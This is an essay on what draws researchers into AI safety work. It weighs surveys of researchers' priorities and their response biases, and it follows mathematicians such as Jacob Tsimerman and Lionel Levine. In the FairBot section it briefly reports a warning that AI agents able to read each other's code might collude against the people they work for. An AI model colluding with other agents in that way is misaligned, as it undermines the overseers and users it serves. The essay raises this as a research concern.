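A survey from University College London seems to give a very different picture. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 4,260 researchers in mid-2024. When asked what one thing most worried them about AI, only 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs were all named more often.

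The two surveys' results are compatible. Grace and colleagues' definition of safety research covers any risk from AI, so someone who worries most about misinformation can want more of it. The 70% therefore doesn't measure support for alignment research in particular. The 3% also doesn't show that researchers dismiss existential risk, because a question about a single concern misses people for whom alignment is a second or third worry.

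The results also depend on how the survey's categories are grouped. O'Donovan and colleagues separated "black box" models (3.8%) and unreliable performance (4.0%) from alignment, although many alignment researchers work on both. Adding those two categories to alignment and existential risk would bring the total to as much as 15%, more than any single category in the survey.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports how 272 experts prioritised risks. But experts' worries are a poor guide to research priorities, because a serious risk may need a new law more than it needs another experiment.

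### Why stated priorities can mislead

Most people ignore these surveys. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers and heard from 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516. About 7.6% started the survey, and only about 4.3% gave answers that the researchers could use. If $q$ is the share of non-respondents who want safety research to have a higher priority, the share among everyone AI Impacts contacted is

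$$0.15 \times 0.70 + 0.85\,q$$

This is a majority only if $q$ is above about 46%. Non-respondents would have to be at least 23 percentage points less supportive than respondents to overturn the result, a very large but possible difference.

AI Impacts took sensible steps to avoid a biased sample. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, and it paid people to take part. It accepts that safety researchers were probably more likely than others to respond. But only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if they all wanted more priority for safety, removing them would lower the share of respondents who wanted this from 70% to about 67%.

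Less obvious selection effects may still have raised the figure. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that authors with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as the average person to take part. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a rough look at the 2022 data, found that researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research. A survey with too few senior researchers will probably slightly overstate support for alignment research.

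Smaller surveys are easier to skew. Most of the safety researchers in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) came from one fellowship in Cambridge. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views, given them memos that argued for a particular agenda, and then polled them. Agreement among people selected in these ways is weak evidence of what the wider field believes.

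O'Brien and colleagues' survey has a different problem. It asked people to rate areas they knew well, which made the answers better informed but meant that many respondents were judging their own subject. They also had a reason to be generous, since the tractability question in effect asked whether $10 million for their subject would be well spent. All but one of the 53 respondents named at least one area as both important and tractable. O'Brien and colleagues call this a strong signal for funders, but we would also expect it from people who had built careers on these subjects.

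Respondents' tendency to overrate their own area affects the ranking only if some groups do it more than others. With three or four raters per area, one enthusiast can change an area's position a lot. The low scores for machine-learning theory suggest that at least some respondents were candid about their own work, though they may also have had less reason to exaggerate, since few people study optimisation to prevent disasters.

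Survey respondents can say that a topic matters without giving anything up, just as the Fast Grants winners could say they would change their research "a lot" without having to do it. A better survey would ask each researcher to divide an imaginary $100 million among all the areas, then report separately how much they gave to their own area. It would also ask what they planned to work on next year, so that someone could later check whether they did it.

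## Researchers who changed direction, and why

A researcher's change of subject is better evidence of what matters to them, or at least of what it takes to make them move, than a high rating they give a topic in a survey, because changing subject takes time and sometimes damages their reputation. Their own explanations still need checking. Someone who has just joined an AI company would rather cite concern for humanity's future than the salary, and may sincerely remember that concern as the reason.

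### Which came first?

Four dates can help rule out explanations for a researcher's change of direction: when the researcher first published on the new topic, first received a grant for it, changed jobs, and publicly explained the change. If a professor published on AI safety in 2021 and won a safety grant in 2023, the grant didn't lead to the first paper, though it may explain why the professor's whole lab now works on the subject.

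The dates of papers and job announcements can mislead. Papers often appear months after the research, and a professor may write one to improve a grant application. A company makes its offer before anyone announces the job. A researcher's explanation for a move deserves more trust if it was given beforehand, because afterwards the researcher has a decision to defend.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
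|---|---|
| Conviction | The researcher writes about the problem before any money or job appears, and gives something up to work on it |
| Money | New work begins after a grant or a call for proposals, and fades when the funding ends |
| New technical possibilities | Researchers with different funders and employers move soon after the same advance |
| A job offer | Work on the topic begins around the time of the offer and follows the employer's interests |

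Good Ventures lists Roger Grosse, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto, among the winners of its 2022 alignment grants, under interpretability. That date alone is consistent with every row of the table. Choosing between the rows would require Grosse's papers from before the award and some account of why he applied.

It is unclear whether Philip Koopman, who studied how vision systems miss people in high-visibility vests, changed direction. GBH's *Philip Koopman* credits him with almost 30 years of work on the safety of autonomous vehicles, a period that includes Uber's hiring from his university and the closure of Argo AI. It also describes him as a consultant in "Embodied AI Safety", a phrase that covers robots as well as cars. He may have taken up new problems or given the old ones a broader name. His long commitment to vehicle safety suggests that he didn't follow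 fashion, but it doesn't show whether he turned down better opportunities.

### A number theorist turns to AI safety

The available dates are much more complete for Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto who won the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in July 2026. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) covers his career up to the medal, and news reports cover the rest.

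| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 2024 | Starts choosing projects with the Fields Medal in mind |
| July 2025 | Publishes a paper on how AI could kill everyone |
| January 2026 | Learns that he has won the medal |
| July 2026 | Receives the medal and announces a job in AI safety at OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Announces an institute for mathematicians, with $10 million from Coefficient Giving |
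| January 2027 | The institute's first full research semester is due to begin |

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) came out about a year before the job and the grant. It sorts the ways AI could kill all or nearly all humans into five categories. Critch and Tsimerman hoped that describing these futures in public would build support for preventing them. OpenAI and Coefficient probably didn't prompt the paper, unless Tsimerman already had the job or the grant in mind. According to Manifund, Andrew Critch sits on the board of the company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds. That connection may have helped Tsimerman enter the field, but it isn't evidence that anyone paid him to.

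So conviction came first, but the paper shows only that he was worried, not that he had a new research agenda. He posted 11 papers in 2024 and 2025. In August 2025, a month after the one on extinction, he and a colleague posted a dense calculation in number theory that he had avoided for years. If conviction had been enough to make him change direction, we would expect him to have started then.

Tsimerman's reason for finishing the calculation is unusually direct evidence of how career rewards shape an agenda, because he describes the incentive plainly and says when it began to affect him. He had preferred to work on whatever seemed fun. About two years before the award, he realised that he had a chance of winning the medal, which goes only to mathematicians under 40. He told Quanta Magazine that he then gave up the side projects he did for pleasure and concentrated on "high-return" work.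 He says he sacrificed enjoyment to impress the mathematicians who would judge his work, including the prize committee.

After January 2026, Tsimerman no longer had that incentive. He had made a similar choice as a teenager, when he retired from competitions after a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad because competing again could only spoil his record. A mathematician who likes to win gives up less by leaving just after winning the biggest prize available than by leaving while still hoping for it.

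AI was also getting better at mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI's model disproved a well-known geometry conjecture that Tsimerman had tried to resolve himself. By July he expected AI to be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years. He had stopped taking graduate students, because a student who began an ordinary project might be training for a career that wouldn't exist. He also worried that people who enjoy mathematics for the problem-solving might no longer want to do it.

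In the choice model's terms, the value $v$ that Tsimerman placed on number theory was falling as the value he placed on AI safety was rising. His 2025 paper helps separate these reasons because, according to Quanta, AI was still struggling with school-level competition problems when he wrote it. Fear of being replaced therefore can't easily explain why he was worried about extinction in 2025, though it could explain much of why he left number theory in 2026.

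### The job and the institute

*U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* (2026) reports that Tsimerman thinks AI safety is the most important question of our time and that the best place to work on it is inside a machine-learning company. The job offer seems to explain where he went more than why he changed direction. His view that the work is best done inside a company fits what embedded evaluators say about access, since some questions about training need internal models and records.

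OpenAI may also have offered him a lot of money, though his pay isn't public. His earlier career choice counts against pay as the main reason. As a graduate student he interned at Jane Street, a trading firm, and worked part time for another investment firm, then chose academic research because he found it freer, even though finance could have made him rich much earlier. His priorities may have changed between the ages of 22 and 38, however.

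He was also on leave from a professorship, so he could presumably go back. Theories of Everything, a podcast that interviewed him ten days after the medal, described him as leaving academia temporarily and grieving as he did so. The grief suggests that he was still giving something up.

Less than seven weeks after winning the Fields Medal, Tsimerman was launching the Mathematical AI Safety Institute as its scientific director. *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from and work with the engineers and researchers who develop the most advanced models. The coverage doesn't make clear whether he kept his post at OpenAI, which matters because the institute presents itself as unaffiliated with any company.

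Money probably did make a difference here. Tsimerman was able to worry about AI without a grant, but he needed one to have much chance of bringing 30 professors to California. Coefficient Giving approved the $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. That short gap suggests the funder was backing a person and a plan it already liked, rather than gradually shifting his interests towards its own. We would know more if either side said who contacted whom. Coefficient was also looking for people to start new organisations, and thought many employees of frontier AI companies could achieve more by leaving to run their own projects.

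Funding records alone would give the wrong date for the move. Manifund found that the $10 million was still missing from Coefficient's public grants database in November 2026, so a researcher who relied on the database would conclude that Tsimerman had founded the institute without support from the field's largest donor.

The institute is relevant here mainly because it is meant to change what other researchers work on. Coefficient says the institute's purpose is to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Through seminars, working groups and guest lectures, the institute plans to provide colleagues, which an ordinary grant can't easily buy.

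The institute also plans to avoid some of the delays of academic publishing by releasing ideas as lecture notes or blog posts when necessary, without waiting for peer review, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. Tsimerman told the magazine that the institute's members "really aren't interested in credit at all" and would be thrilled if someone else solved the problem first. A Fields medallist can give up credit without risking a career, as can most professors with permanent jobs, but a postdoc who spent a semester writing excellent blog posts might struggle to get hired because hiring committees look for credit.

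### An invitation to mathematicians

Five days after news of the institute broke, the mathematician Lionel Levine finished *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey with a similar purpose. He appeals openly to conviction. He describes a "civic" mathematician who chooses problems out of duty to a wider community, and asks which of the theorems mathematicians might prove deserve the effort.

Levine also tries to make it easier for mathematicians to move into AI safety by organising the material by branch of mathematics, so that readers can turn straight to their own, and by keeping machine-learning jargon to a minimum. Each section ends with at least one open problem that a working mathematician can attempt without any experience in AI safety.

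The section on logic and game theory is a good example of what this involves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can find a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise betrays. When two FairBots play each other, they seem to be stuck, because each must prove that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself.

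A result called Löb's theorem gets them out of it. Let $\Box\varphi$ mean that some proof of the statement $\varphi$ exists in PA, a standard system of arithmetic, and let $\vdash$ mean "proves". The theorem is

$$\text{if } PA \vdash (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } PA \vdash \varphi$$

Let $\varphi$ be "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of $\varphi$ existed, each program would find the proof it needs and cooperate, so $\varphi$ would be true. PA can prove this implication from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, PA can therefore prove $\varphi$, so the proof exists and both FairBots cooperate. If PA proves only true things about the programs, FairBot also never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

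This FairBot may have to search forever. A more realistic version gives up after checking every proof of up to $k$ symbols, and two copies of it still cooperate if $k$ is large enough. One of Levine's open problems is how large $k$ must be. An answer would show whether this kind of cooperation is possible with a practical amount of computation.

A logician could start on that immediately, without learning how to train a neural network. This makes the invitation attractive, but it also makes it hard to tell whether someone who accepts has changed agenda. A paper on the lengths of proofs could appear in a logic journal with an opening paragraph about AI, and nobody could tell from the title whether it was alignment research or relabelled logic. A fair test is whether the logician goes on to study questions about AI itself, such as how closely real AI agents resemble the programs in the theorem.

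Today's AI systems don't much resemble the agents in the FairBot theorem. Levine says that even the engineers who design these systems often can't understand how they think, and it's hard to prove anything useful about an opponent like that. The survey calls the theorem a proof of concept and warns that agents able to read each other might also collude against the people they work for.

Still, some of this work would address a gap that experts see. Research on how AI systems interact ranked fairly high in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, and Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on it. Tsimerman wants mathematicians to study a closely related topic, how groups of AI agents behave. He also wants proofs that such systems won't act in unintended ways, but the experts were less encouraging about formal verification.

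More broadly, Levine argues that AI needs mathematicians because somebody has to define what a system should do before anybody can train or test it. If a company wants a content recommender to benefit its users but never defines "benefit", it may measure hours of use instead, and content that makes people angry will score well. The control theorists who won NSF's grants could begin with a definition of a safe state, whereas Levine is asking mathematicians to help where no such definition exists.

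Whether mathematicians take up AI safety may depend on whether their departments count it as mathematics. Levine, crediting the mathematician Ravi Vakil, says the profession has marginalised itself before by treating subjects such as cryptography and mathematical statistics as belonging to other fields. If it does the same with AI safety, a young mathematician who works on it could publish good papers and still find no department that wants to hire them.

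### Was the money already there?

Money for this kind of work existed well before 2026. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) argued for combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs to keep powerful AI from doing harm. Dalrymple wrote it for ARIA, the British government agency behind the £59 million programme on AI with mathematical guarantees. Outside that programme, ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 smaller projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each. Together they cost at most £7.5 million (roughly $10 million), about what Coefficient first gave to Tsimerman's institute.

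Interest was also growing before Coefficient's grant. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran a six-week *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'* in November and December 2025, and the organisers wrote that many mathematicians wanted to contribute. That counts against the idea that one donor created the demand, although the organisers had a reason to say people were interested in their topic.

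In August 2026, ARIA merged its mathematics area into a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. The projects continue, but any mathematicians who took up "mathematics for safe AI" because a government had named it now work under a different heading. A month later, a philanthropist funded very similar work.

Some of the new money for mathematicians is not for safety, and they don't need to be concerned about extinction to benefit from it. In October, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced $15 million to help mathematicians adapt to the rise of AI in their field, 1.5 times the grant to Tsimerman's institute.

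Not every mathematician unsettled by AI turns to safety. Ken Ono left the University of Virginia for Axiom Math, a start-up that develops AI tools to check mathematical proofs. Such tools might later check computer code, which could be lucrative. Ono told Physics Today that his salary was similar to what Virginia had paid him, but that he also had shares. The company was valued at $1.6 billion earlier in the year, so a hypothetical 0.1% stake would be worth $1.6 million on paper. Ono says he wants to help researchers use AI to think more creatively, and new technical possibilities explain his choice better than fear of AI does, although his shares mean that money can't be ruled out as a motive.

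The sudden improvement in AI mathematics might lead a mathematician to change direction in 2026, but Ono and Tsimerman both faced it, so it can't explain why Ono chose a start-up and Tsimerman chose AI safety. Explaining that requires knowing more about the two men, and the best available evidence is Tsimerman's 2025 paper.

Most moves made in 2026 are hard to explain because AI progress strengthened all four explanations at once. It made the dangers seem closer, gave mathematicians new tools, and brought AI companies the revenue to hire people. Coefficient says faster progress, including that revenue growth, is a large part of why it now gives more money more quickly. A mathematician who took up AI safety in September 2026 could truthfully give any of these reasons, and the date of the move wouldn't help much in telling them apart. Dates are more useful in Tsimerman's case because he had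 put his worry in writing before most of this happened.

### Why famous cases mislead

Tsimerman is a nearly ideal subject for this method because journalists interviewed him repeatedly and asked why he was moving. That is also a good reason not to generalise from him, since an ordinary number theorist who starts a project on AI agents gets no press profile and probably never writes down the reason.

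Funding also affects famous researchers differently. Coefficient's first grant to Tsimerman's institute was about 24 times as large as the one the University of Waterloo announced for two professors working on AI agents. Someone whom a funder is eager to support can develop an interest first and find the money later, while a less famous academic may have to find a call for proposals first and develop the interest while writing the application. A collection of well-known cases will therefore make conviction look more important, and money less important, than they are for most researchers.

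Changing direction is also harder for some researchers than for others. The biomedical scientists Myers studied wanted far more money before they would accept even a modest change of topic. A Fields medallist on leave from a permanent job doesn't have to persuade reviewers that he is clever or worry that a failed project will end his career.

A list of researchers who changed direction also leaves out those who tried and failed, and those who decided not to move. Some mathematicians will read Levine's survey, spend three months on a problem, get nowhere and go back to what they were doing. Others will turn down a well-paid job because they think their present subject matters more. Neither group has much reason to publicize its decision. If most people who try to move give up, the list will make moving look much easier than it is.

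Famous researchers also matter because their choices change other people's incentives. Tsimerman said he didn't know what to do with a graduate student in mathematics "who's not very AI motivated". Even with no grant on offer, a student who hoped to study number theory with him has lost a possible adviser, and one who likes AI may have a better chance of working with him than before.

The institute could provide much better evidence than its founder's biography does. It has room for up to 30 faculty in a semester, and if more apply, someone could compare what the accepted and rejected applicants publish over the following five years, including blog posts. The same comparison would work for people who seek money to change careers. Coefficient used to run a fund for that, and in September 2026 the programme moved to BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. Most of the programme's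 applicants are not famous, and researchers could learn as much from those it rejects as from those it funds.
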